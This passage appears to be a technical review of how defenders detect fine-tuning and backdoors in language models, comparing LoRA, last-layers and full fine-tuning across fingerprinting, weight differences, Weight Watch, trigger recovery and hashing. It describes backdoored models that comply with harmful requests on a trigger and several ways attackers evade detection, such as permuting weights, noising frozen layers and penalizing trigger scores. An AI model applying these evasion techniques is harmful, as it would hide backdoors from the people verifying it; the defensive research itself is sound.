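Whether early or late layers have the larger gᵢ is hard to predict. The first output token depends only on what the final layer produces at the last position in the prompt, so an update to that layer's feed-forward matrices can affect the token only through that position. An update to an earlier layer acts at every position, and attention in later layers can carry the resulting changes to the last position. But the effect of an update near the output passes through fewer layers that might dampen it. Bai and colleagues' proposition that all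 layers respond to the same prompts allows the sensitivities to differ widely, so it doesn't determine which layers have the larger gᵢ.

### The square-root prediction

If every layer has the same sensitivity *g* and receives an update of the same size *ρ*, changing *k* layers gives an average squared shift of *k*g²ρ², so the typical shift grows with the square root of *k*. Changing three layers then produces 43% of the shift that changing all the layers would produce in a 16-layer model (√(3/16)), 35% in a 24-layer model and 31% in a 32-layer model.

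Detecting a smaller shift from text also takes more answers. For small updates, the best possible test would need about 5.3 times as many answers to detect the three-layer change in the 16-layer model as to detect a change to all 16 layers. In the 32-layer model, it would need 10.7 times as many.

If the total update size is fixed instead, spreading the update over three layers or 32 gives the same average shift. Each of the *k* layers receives an update 1/√k times as large as the total, and *k* cancels out of the formula. Rank similarly made no difference to the average shift in the earlier calculation for a single matrix.

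The learning rate determines which case is closer to real training. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however many layers it trains, so using the same rate should produce similar updates in each trained layer, and the square-root prediction should roughly apply. But *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* gives a scaling under which the best rate for training three of 24 layers is about 2.8 times the best rate for training all of them. If update size is proportional to the learning rate, the higher rate cancels the predicted reduction to 0.35 almost exactly.

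The least realistic assumption is that the layers' effects are unrelated. Training changes every layer to reduce the same loss, so on text that resembles the training data, the shifts from different layers should tend to reinforce one another. If the shifts from any two layers have a cosine similarity of *c*, the average squared shift becomes

k g² ρ² [1 + (k − 1)c]

If *c* is only 0.1, changing three of 32 layers gives 0.17 of the full shift instead of 0.31. For updates of equal total size, changing all 32 layers would still shift the logits 1.8 times as far as changing three. The number of layers could therefore matter for trained updates apart from their total size, especially on prompts close to the training data.

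Differences in sensitivity between layers can have an equally large effect. If the last three layers of a 32-layer model are each twice as sensitive as the others, changing only those three produces 0.54 of the full shift, about as much as changing nine layers would if all layers were equally sensitive.

### Do the last-three detection rates fit the prediction?

The five models in ESF and RESF have between 16 and 32 layers. The table compares the predicted shift with each study's detection rate for last-layers fine-tuning. Each rate is for one fingerprint and is averaged over clean and poisoned data.

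| Model | Layers | Predicted shift, relative to all layers | ESF detection | RESF detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.43 | 81.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.35 | 46.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0.33 | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 0.31 | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.31 | 60.2% | 70.4% |

The share of layers changed does not explain the differences in detection rate between models. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers, yet on clean data ESF detected last-layers fine-tuning 95.2% of the time on LLaMA and 55.4% on Mistral, while RESF detected it more often on Mistral. Qwen-2.5-0.5B has the second-largest predicted shift, but its detection rate is the lowest with ESF and the second-lowest with RESF.

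This is a weak test of the prediction, because the models also differ in their prompts and in how they respond to training. Some of ESF's difference between LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral has little to do with the last layers. ESF also detected full fine-tuning less often on Mistral (72.0% against 100% on clean data) and 4-bit quantization less often (55.6% against 71.2%), so its Mistral prompts seem less sensitive in general. In RESF, by contrast, the detection rates for full fine-tuning are similar on the two models (78.8% for LLaMA-3-8B and 75.9% for Mistral), but those for the last three layers differ by 16 points.

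Even within one model, comparing full fine-tuning with last-layers fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of changing more layers. Full fine-tuning also trains the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) and the output head, both of which stay frozen when only the last layers are trained. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a single matrix serves as both the embeddings and the output head, and it holds about 28% of the weights.

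Quantization is a more informative comparison because it rounds weights in every transformer layer. In ESF, one fingerprint detected the following shares of modified models.

| Model | Last three layers, clean data | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 81.4% | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 45.6% | 81.2% | 63.2% |

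On both LLaMA models, fine-tuning three layers was easier to detect than quantizing all of them, but on the small Qwen model it was harder. The number of layers changed can therefore matter less than how their weights are changed. However, fine-tuning and quantization differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of the number of layers.

### What tests on image classifiers add

Researchers developed tamper tests for image classifiers before applying the idea to language models. A classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so the tester looks for images whose labels flip after a small change to the weights. Detection rates from these tests don't carry over to language models, but some of the methods are meant for testers who don't know where the weights will change.

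Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, one of the earliest methods, directly accounts for where the weights change. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as selecting images that together activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. This is useful when neurons output exactly zero for negative inputs, because a small change to the weights feeding an inactive neuron doesn't affect the network's answer. Another image that activates the neuron may reveal the change. Language models with smooth activation functions such as SwiGLU rarely produce exact zeros, so their updates are less likely to stay completely hidden.

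Bai, He and colleagues' own method, IBSF, uses images for which the classifier gives several categories nearly equal probabilities. They argue that an image's expected sensitivity is log *K* when *K* categories are tied, which gives 0.69 for two categories and 1.10 for three. The argument assumes that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary between categories in any direction. Border inputs are a later application of a similar idea to language models.

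But an unmodified classifier also scores log *K*, because the proof defines sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the original and modified predictions, and the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy. The score therefore doesn't measure change, and since the formula doesn't depend on how many layers changed or by how much, it can't be used to predict which scope is easier to detect. Testing near a decision boundary is still sensible, because a small shift there can flip the label.

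*SDBF* presents another test for classifiers and also criticizes earlier boundary methods for lacking a theoretical explanation of why images near a boundary are more sensitive. It uses images near "steep" boundaries, where the outputs react strongly to tampering, and selects them to cover different parts of the boundary. Covering more of the boundary is another way to prepare for tampering when the tester doesn't know where the model was changed.

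In experiments on three image datasets, IBSF outperformed sensitive-sample fingerprinting and PublicCheck, which uses images near the boundary between two categories. The attacks tested included hidden triggers, model compression and flipped bits in the stored weights.

The number of changed layers may be a poor guide to how easy a modification is to detect. For example, in bf16, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 turns it into about 7 × 10³⁶, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by 0.6%. Both attacks change one weight in one layer, but only the first is likely to wreck the model's answers.

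### How few weights must change?

The TinyChange benchmark varies how many weights change and by how much, but spreads the changes across the whole model. Its pruned versions set a fraction of the weights to zero, choosing either the smallest weights or a random selection. Chauvin and colleagues found these limits at an AUC of 0.9:

| Test | Smallest share of weights removed with good detection |
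|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 1 in 2 |
| Algebra questions | 1 in 16 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 in 1,024 or fewer |

The smallest fraction in the benchmark is 1 weight in 1,024, which is about 480,000 weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Log-probability tracking may also detect changes to smaller fractions. The last three layers of the simplified 32-layer model from earlier contain 96 in every 1,024 weights, or 96 times the benchmark's smallest fraction. A tester with log probabilities can therefore detect some changes to far fewer weights than fine-tuning the last layers can alter.

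The size of these changes depends heavily on which weights pruning removes. The next table gives the size of the update as a share of the size of all the weights together, assuming the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Share of weights removed | Random selection | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 16 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 27% |

Removing 1 in 1,024 weights at random produces an update about 1,400 times larger than removing the same number of the smallest weights. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that log-probability tracking can detect the removal of 512 times fewer weights than Model Equality Testing. That corresponds to an update about 23 times smaller if weights are removed at random, and about 12,000 times smaller if the smallest are removed first. They report one detection limit per test without separating the two kinds of pruning,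 so the tests' sensitivity to update size remains unclear.

TinyChange also adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation between 2⁻¹⁵ (0.00003) and 1. Chauvin and colleagues later lowered the minimum to 2⁻³⁰, about one billionth, and the smallest pruned fraction to 1 in 1,048,576, which is 471 weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both papers plot their noise results but don't give a detection limit in the text.

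Because of rounding, the noise scale also affects how many weights differ from the original. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noisy version is stored in bf16, noise of 2⁻¹⁵ changes about a third of them after rounding. Noise of 2⁻³⁰ changes only about one in 90,000. A tester who detects very small noise may therefore be detecting a change to a small number of weights that were close to zero.

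TinyChange's results for its pruning and noise versions show that some tests can detect very sparse changes. But none of these versions confines the change to chosen layers, so the results don't show whether a change to three layers is harder to detect than a change to 32.

### An experiment that varies the layers

The simplest way to test the square-root prediction would be to add noise to chosen layers of a 32-layer model. The experimenter could change 1, 3, 8, 16 or all 32 layers, and place the smaller groups near the input, in the middle or near the output. Each version would need two noise settings:

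- With the same update size in every changed layer, the prediction is that the logit shift grows with the square root of the number of layers.
- With the same total update size, the prediction is that the number of layers makes no difference.

Comparing groups of the same number and size would then show the effect of position. Adding noise requires no training, so the experimenter could make hundreds of versions with little compute.

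Trained updates need a second test because their effects in different layers may reinforce one another. One option is to restore a fully fine-tuned model's original weights everywhere except in the chosen layers. This keeps the directions that training produced, and the experimenter can rescale the remaining changes so that their total size stays the same however many layers are chosen. Some prompts should resemble the training data and others should not, because reinforcement should be stronger on the first kind.

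These hybrid models would be useful for measuring shifts, but they don't represent an attack well, because their layers were trained to work with others that the experimenter has since removed. The experimenter should therefore train a third set of models, updating only the chosen layers in each, until all the models perform the new behaviour equally well.

In all three tests, the experimenter should record the logit shift as well as the detection rate, because with several fingerprints the detection rate may be too close to 100% to show differences between layers. The experiment would also need more modified models than the ten per type that Bai and colleagues trained. If models vary as much as ESF's results on the small Qwen model suggest, it would need about 44 models for each combination of number, position and size to get an average with a standard error of 5 points.

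## What can a tester learn from the weights or from full output probabilities?

A tester who holds both the suspect's weights and a trusted copy can detect stored changes by subtracting one from the other and checking for any nonzero difference. The comparison involves no sampling, so it never misses a stored change or flags an exact copy. The scope of fine-tuning doesn't affect this, because the comparison detects even a LoRA update too small to show up in any test of the outputs, as long as at least one weight still differs after rounding.

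A hash, a short code computed from a whole file, can show whether the weights changed with less work than subtraction. But Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, notes that hashes also stop matching after legitimate changes, such as quantization or conversion to another file format. Subtraction shows which weights changed and by how much. It doesn't show what kind of training changed them or whether the change is harmful, and the scope of fine-tuning matters for both.

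### What each scope leaves in the difference

The scope of fine-tuning affects which matrices have an all-zero difference and the rank of the difference in the others. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The table shows the pattern before any rounding for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers and 896-by-896 query matrices.

| Scope | Matrices that stay identical | Non-zero singular values in a changed query matrix |
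|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | Up to 896 |
| Last three layers | All in the first 21 layers, and the embeddings | Up to 896 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | All feed-forward matrices, and the embeddings | At most 8 |

If whole matrices are unchanged after fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that they were frozen. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calls freezing "self-announcing" for this reason. Scattered unchanged weights are much weaker evidence, because rounding can also leave weights unchanged. In the 40-step experiment described earlier, rounding left 93% to 99% of this model's weights identical after full fine-tuning.

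Low rank is weaker evidence of LoRA, since full fine-tuning can also produce it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proves that if a matrix receives the same input at every step of gradient descent, its total update has rank one. Each step adds a column multiplied by the same row, so the steps sum to a single column times that row. Real training data give a matrix many different inputs, but a very narrow fine-tune could still concentrate its update in a few directions.

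### How rounding and quantization blur the pattern

Merging a LoRA update into the weights and storing the result in bf16 usually destroys the update's exact low rank but leaves the low-rank pattern visible. Suppose a rank-8 update changes each weight in an 896 by 896 matrix by about 0.0001, and its eight directions are equally strong, so each of its eight singular values is about 0.032. If the weights are all near 0.02, rounding adds errors of up to 0.00006. These errors behave much like random noise, which makes all 896 singular values non-zero but adds none above about 0.002. A tester could therefore still see eight large values and a long, low tail by plotting the singular values, but not by counting the non-zero ones.

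Rounding can erase the low-rank pattern of much smaller updates. In the earlier calculation, one LoRA step at TinyChange's learning rate changed about one weight in a thousand after rounding. In this matrix, that is about 800 isolated entries, which give the difference matrix a rank of several hundred. Comparing the weights still shows that someone changed the model, but not that they used LoRA.

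Quantization is a bigger problem. In a simplified 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced levels between −0.05 and 0.05, the levels are 0.0067 apart, and rounding errors alone produce singular values of up to about 0.115. The LoRA update's singular values of 0.032 are too small to distinguish from these. Rounding also changes the frozen layers, so they no longer match the trusted copy.

A tester who knows the quantization method can recover some of this information by quantizing the trusted copy with the same software and settings. Frozen matrices should then match exactly again. In the matrices that LoRA changed, only about 1% of the weights would round to a different quantization level, so the tester could identify which matrices were trained but probably not the rank of the update.

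### Large differences that change nothing

Two models can have very different weights and still compute the same function. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways this can happen in a transformer. For example, swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block doesn't change the output if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Doubling all the query weights in an attention head and halving all the key weights doesn't change the output either, because the calculation uses only their product.

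An attacker can use these symmetries to hide a real change. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) permuted a backdoored model's hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, which bf16 can represent without rounding. The model's answers stayed exactly the same, but the difference between its weights and the original model's became mostly noise.

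Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix hides what a change does, but a tester can still see that the matrix has changed. A random shuffle typically produces a difference about 1.4 times as large as the matrix. In Khilar's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their size, so the difference from shuffling is more than a thousand times larger. Zhong and Raghunathan make the same point about evading their own method.

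The tester can also compare quantities that these tricks leave alone. If Q and K are the query and key weights of one attention head, rescaling doesn't affect the product QKᵀ. After LoRA, the product changes by

(Q + ΔQ)(K + ΔK)ᵀ − QKᵀ = ΔQ(K + ΔK)ᵀ + QΔKᵀ

If both updates have rank 8, each term on the right has rank at most 8, so the product's change has rank at most 16. In a head 64 numbers wide, full fine-tuning could produce a change of rank 128. A tester should therefore still be able to detect LoRA after this kind of disguise, although this is only a calculation and rounding would blur the low rank as before.

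*Origin Tracer* (2025) presents a test for whether a model is a LoRA fine-tune of a particular base model when its publisher may have permuted or rescaled the weights to hide this. The test also estimates the LoRA rank. Knowing the base model helps a tester choose the right trusted copy, but the test does not show whether the fine-tuning was harmful.

### Weight Watch

Knowing which directions changed can help a tester find the behaviour behind them. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Weight Watch, monitors a running model for prompts that set off behaviour learned in fine-tuning. For each layer it uses two matrices, the attention output projection and the last feed-forward matrix, because these write the layer's results into the running vector that later layers read (the residual stream). The difference in one such matrix adds the following to its output:

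ΔW · m = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · m) uᵢ

Here m is the input to the matrix. Each vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ is the direction the fine-tuned model adds to the residual stream when that pattern appears, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the effect. Weight Watch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

It then processes normal conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any later conversation whose similarity falls outside one of these ranges. After n − 1 normal conversations, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank in similarity to a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with its last three layers left out,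 as in the paper, has 1,160 directions, so the limit after 45,000 conversations is about 5%. The measured rates for backdoored models were between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because unusual conversations set new extremes on many directions at once.

The backdoored models in the experiments refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that Weight Watch flagged before the model began its answer and by the time it finished. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their full fine-tunes on data from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark that also supplied the LoRA models. These fine-tunes often gave incoherent answers, so Zhong and Raghunathan later replaced them with models trained on new data.

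| Backdoor | LoRA | Full, new data | Full, BackdoorLLM data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badnet (one trigger) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 82% / 99% |
| CTBA (two strings needed together) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 38% / 56% |
| MTBA (several triggers) | 27% / 67% | 93% / 93% | 47% / 73% |

In the paper's summary, Zhong and Raghunathan claim that Weight Watch flags 93% to 100% of triggered conversations across nine setups, but the rate for LoRA with several triggers is 67%. They suggest that this rate is low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in normal conversations. They repeated the LoRA training with three rarer triggers and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain little of the shortfall.

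These results don't show that either scope is easier to monitor. Full fine-tuning does at least as well as LoRA in every row with the new data, but worse in two of the three rows with the BackdoorLLM data. For CTBA, retraining the full fine-tunes on the new data raised the rate by the end of the answer from 56% to 100%, which closed the gap with LoRA.

In principle, LoRA should suit Weight Watch, but only if it changes the two matrices that the method reads. Petrowitsch and colleagues give BackdoorLLM's LoRA rank as 8, so 20 directions would cover everything the update can write through a matrix, whereas for full fine-tuning they cover only the strongest part. If LoRA adapts only the query and value matrices, as Hu, Shen and colleagues did in the GPT-3 example from the original LoRA paper, the difference in both monitored matrices would be exactly zero and Weight Watch would have no directions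 to follow.

### Can the difference name the backdoor?

Weight Watch can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues try to read the hidden behaviour from the weights before that happens. They take the four strongest output directions from the same two matrices in each layer and turn each direction into a ranked list of words. The simplest method applies the model's output head directly to the direction, skipping the later layers. Two alternatives, the J-lens and the J++-lens, first multiply the direction by a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform it.

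Each method's score is how high it ranks a word that describes the backdoor, out of 72,558 candidates. The J++-lens ranks a whale-related word first for a Qwen3.5-4B model that steers its answers towards whales when its input contains a trigger. These scores are for comparing methods, because a real tester would not know which word to look for.

Only one of the five backdoors was trained both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Its trigger, "BadMagic", makes the model comply with harmful requests, and its target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word. In the "hidden" versions, training also penalized the model for giving probability to words such as "Sure" on prompts without the trigger.

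| What the tester compares | Full | Full, hidden | LoRA | LoRA, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read by the output head | 11 | 15 | 14 | 32 |
| Weights, read by the J-lens | 14 | 3 | 15 | 24 |
| Weights, read by the J++-lens | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Activations, read by the output head | 1,540 | 1,353 | 6,568 | 3,527 |

All three ways of reading the weights rank a refusal word in the top 32 for both scopes. The activation comparison does much worse, and its results for LoRA are close to chance, since a random ordering would place the best of the 15 target words at about rank 4,500 on average.

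The gap between ranks 7 and 1 is weak evidence about the effect of scope. Each model had only one training run, and Petrowitsch and colleagues treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The training settings also differed: the LoRA model trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the fully fine-tuned model for three epochs at 10⁻⁵. The LoRA model's backdoor was also weaker. It complied with 73% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 95% for the fully fine-tuned model.

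The results from the control models are a more serious problem. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The LoRA control ranked refusal words as high as the LoRA backdoor did, and the fully fine-tuned backdoor ranked them only slightly higher than its control. In these models, the method found that training had affected refusals, which is also true of a harmless fine-tune that teaches a model to refuse. The controls for the other four backdoors did not rank the target words highly.

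The choice of which matrices to train had a much clearer effect than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the whale backdoor with a rank-64 LoRA that left the matrices writing to the residual stream unchanged. The backdoor still worked, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 261 with the J++-lens. Comparing activations worked better on this version, and the highest-ranked whale word rose from rank 131 to rank 4. Subtracting the original weights from the modified ones would also have immediately shown which matrices had changed.

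### Reading the trigger

The matrices at the input side of a layer can reveal the trigger itself. Training must change them so that the layer responds to the trigger, so the change should have an unusually large effect on the trigger's tokens. To score a token, Khilar multiplies the change in each matrix by the vector that would represent the token at that layer of the original model, then takes the length of the result.

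These scores are nearly useless on their own because they depend mostly on the original model. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains at least five harmless fine-tunes and measures how far each token's score in the suspect model lies above the usual range. The method reports only the token with the highest standardized score at any scanned layer.

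The experiments used small models that agree with a user's wrong answer when the trigger is present. Khilar trained every layer but kept the token embeddings frozen. The scan covered layers 0 to 8. A scan counted as a success if the single token it reported was part of the trigger.

| What the attacker did | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Trained all layers | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Froze layers 0–5 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
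| Froze layers 0–5, then trained them on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Froze layers 0–12 | 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| Froze layers 0–12 and filled them with other changes | 0 of 16 | Not tested |

Freezing more of the early layers makes the trigger harder to read because fewer of the changes fall in the layers the method scans. If none of those layers changed, the method moves on to the first layers that did, which is why it still sometimes succeeds when layers 0 to 12 are frozen. Training only the last three of SmolLM2's 32 layers would mean freezing layers 0 to 28, far more than Khilar tested. Khilar didn't test LoRA either.

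The last row shows that an attacker can easily erase the pattern of zeros. Khilar added random noise to the 13 frozen layers, matching the size of an ordinary fine-tuning update. All eight models kept a fully working backdoor, and the method found none of the triggers. Subtracting the original weights would still show that these models had changed, but a tester who relied on the pattern would wrongly conclude that someone had trained all the layers.

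An attacker who knows the method can evade it without freezing anything. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, and recovery fell from two out of two to zero at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of all eight of these models, so a longer list of suspects might include it, but would also include more false ones.

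The learning rate can also cause errors in this kind of test. A version that only detects whether a model has a backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling every difference to a standard size removed both false alarms. Trigger recovery worked at a quarter and at twice the usual rate, though only two models were tested at each.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a related search on their larger model, this time including LoRA. For the BadMagic backdoor, the search ranked a piece of the trigger first after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. An older method, which looks for tokens whose embeddings moved unusually far, gave a rank of 8,106 after full fine-tuning and could not run on LoRA, which had left the embeddings unchanged. But the search also ranked the trigger highly in the control, because the control's training data contained the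 trigger just as often. A tester therefore has to try each candidate on the model to find out whether it does anything.

It isn't clear how well these methods work on large models. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights, and cites a detector of poisoned LoRA adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Without a trusted copy

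A tester who has only the suspect model's weights can't calculate how they differ from the original model's. Zhong and Raghunathan applied Weight Watch to the weights themselves instead of the difference. It worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.

Wolanowsky and colleagues train a second neural network, called a metanetwork, to detect fine-tuning from a model's weights. They represent the model as a graph in which each weight is a connection between two nodes. Reordering the hidden units gives an equivalent graph, so the shuffling described above does not affect the metanetwork's output. They trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare, then used LoRA to fine-tune half of them on Wikipedia, adapting a random selection of matrices in each.

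The best version could tell whether a model had been fine-tuned, with an ROC AUC of 0.956 and an accuracy of 86%. On a second task, identifying the fine-tuned weights inside a model, the AUC was 0.993 and the accuracy 95%. Simpler networks that took the weights as a plain list did little better than guessing on the first task.

The paper also gives a macro-F1 score of 0.952 for the second task, which looks too high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for changed and unchanged weights. A baseline that seems to label every weight as unchanged is right 75.9% of the time, so about 24% of the weights must be in changed matrices. With that split and an accuracy of 95.2%, macro-F1 can't exceed about 0.94. The AUC doesn't have this problem, and the conclusion that the metanetwork can usually locate the changes still holds.

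Surprisingly, this works without a reference, but the conditions were favourable. The models had only 3 to 5 million weights and had all learned from the same text, and the metanetwork had thousands of labelled examples. All the fine-tuning used LoRA on the same new dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the metanetwork would recognize full or last-layers fine-tuning, or a LoRA update trained on something else.

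Messenger's method tests for one kind of harm, the removal of safety training. It feeds the model 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, the prompts are how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups of prompts are in the model's activations, in standard deviations. A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training.

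The test classified 10 of 14 models correctly when Messenger set the thresholds without using the model being tested. Its errors went in both directions:

- DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1, complied with nearly all harmful requests but had a separation of 5.45.
- A version of Gemma 2 whose publisher had removed its tendency to refuse had a separation of 4.54.
- The official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had a separation of only 1.39 and complied with 95% of harmful requests.

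The Mistral result is correct as a warning about the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence of tampering. The measurements are also imprecise. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds.

Messenger adds a second check for testers who have a trusted reference model. It compares the direction separating the two groups in the suspect model with the corresponding direction in the reference. Messenger says that this check catches the Gemma model. But the reported similarity is 0.84, which passes the requirement of more than 0.8. The model would therefore have to fail the other criterion, by showing a change of more than 20% in the separation. Neither check catches DarkIdol.

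This test can't detect last-layers fine-tuning. Messenger reads activations between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, a range that ends at about the 26th layer of a 32-layer model. Training only the last three layers can't affect anything computed before them, so the activations would be identical to the original model's, even if the retrained layers made the model comply with every request. LoRA and full fine-tuning normally change earlier layers too, so the test might detect them.

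### Comparing full output probabilities

With output probabilities for every token, a tester can look for new behaviour without seeing any weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues evaluate a method called Diff Mining, which runs the suspect model and the original on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it records the 100 tokens whose logits increase most from the original to the suspect model. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

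This method identified the ordinary whale backdoor as well as any other, ranking a whale word first. Permuting the weights or leaving the writing matrices untouched made no difference, because neither hides the backdoor's effect on the outputs. But the method depends on the backdoor slightly changing the outputs on ordinary text. When training penalized whale words on prompts without the trigger, the best whale word dropped to rank 8,582, while the J++-lens still found one in the weights at rank 1. An attacker can therefore defeat either method, but no single trick in these experiments defeated both.

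### What the output head reveals about scope

Full probabilities can also show whether the host has changed the output head. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described the idea in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The logits are the head's weights W times the final internal vector r. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but r has only 896 entries. The model's logits therefore always lie in a subspace with at most 896 dimensions, and W alone determines that subspace.

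For example, suppose a head has a single input and its weights for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. An input of 1 gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, and the log probabilities are evenly spaced. If a change in an earlier layer raises the input to 1.2, the logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The gaps are larger but still equal. If the host instead changes the head's second weight to 1.1, the gaps become 0.9 and 1.1. No input to the old head could produce unequal gaps, so the head must have changed.

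Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from each logit, which adds one dimension to the subspace. The tester can then interpret the results as follows.

| Log probabilities | Subspace | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No change that affects these prompts |
| Changed | Unchanged | Last-layers fine-tuning with a frozen head, LoRA on the attention matrices, or a new system prompt |
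| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning, or another change to the head |

This is one of the few output tests that could distinguish full fine-tuning from the other two scopes. It can't distinguish those two from each other, or from a prompt change that leaves the weights unchanged.

Getting enough data is difficult. In Chauvin and colleagues' survey, hosts returned log probabilities for at most 20 tokens. The subspace for Qwen2.5-0.5B has 897 dimensions, so any 20 values will normally fit it. The tester needs values for more than 897 tokens from the same prompt, and several times as many for a larger model. Variation between identical queries could also hide a very small change to the head.

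Finlayson and colleagues also proposed a way to recognize LoRA, but did not test it. If LoRA has changed the head with rank 8, the old and new subspaces share at least 888 of their 896 dimensions, so together they cover at most 904. Full fine-tuning of the head could bring the total to 1,792. A tester who collected enough answers from both models could count the dimensions and work out the rank. If LoRA changed only the attention matrices, as in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, the count would stay at 896 and the test would not detect the change.

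## How should defenders verify a model after its release?

Defenders who hold the weights should compare hashes, which detect every scope of fine-tuning equally well. Defenders who can only query a hosted model need a statistical test, and they should calibrate it on whichever scope is hardest to detect for that model. A cooperative host can also supply evidence of how it trained the model or computed an answer. Some of this evidence requires fewer resources for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, although LoRA is often harder to detect from the model's text.

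### Downloaded weights

The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If a download's hash matches the publisher's, the user has the publisher's file. Fine-tuning breaks the match whether it changes one weight or all of them.

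Checking a model file against a published hash works only if the hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a file on a download site may also be able to replace the hash shown beside it. To let users detect this, the publisher can digitally sign the original hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but users have to get that key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

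A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file, not that the model is safe. Someone who redistributes an "uncensored" model can sign it with their own key, and that signature will also be valid.

A LoRA adapter can change a model's behavior without changing the hash of the original weight file, because a host or redistributor may leave the adapter in a separate file that the software applies when it loads the model. The publisher should therefore sign a list of all the files, including the tokenizer and any prompt template, and users should reject a package that contains any file not on the list.

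*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) notes that a single hash of the whole model shows that something changed but cannot distinguish a rank-8 LoRA update from any other modification. A publisher could list a hash for each matrix, which would show which matrices changed. Last-layers fine-tuning would then appear as matching hashes up to a certain layer and mismatches after it. Finding the rank of a LoRA update would still require subtracting the original weights from the modified ones.

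Quantization also breaks the match, so the publisher can sign each quantized version it approves. Alternatively, users can quantize a verified original themselves and compare the result with the copy they want to check, provided the software gives the same output every time.

A hash is weak evidence of which weights a hosted model is running, because the host can keep a copy of the original file and report its hash while answering queries with different weights.

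### How many prompts does a text test need?

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the scope of fine-tuning. The table uses the single-prompt detection rates that Hu and colleagues report for RESF on Qwen-2.5-0.5B with clean data. Like the earlier calculation for five fingerprints, it assumes that the prompts work independently and that one alarm is enough to flag the model. The last column uses RESF's false positive rate of 1.52% per prompt.

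| Scope | Detected by one prompt | Prompts needed for 99% | Unmodified models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.79% | 3 | 4.5% |
| Last three layers | 59.09% | 6 | 8.8% |
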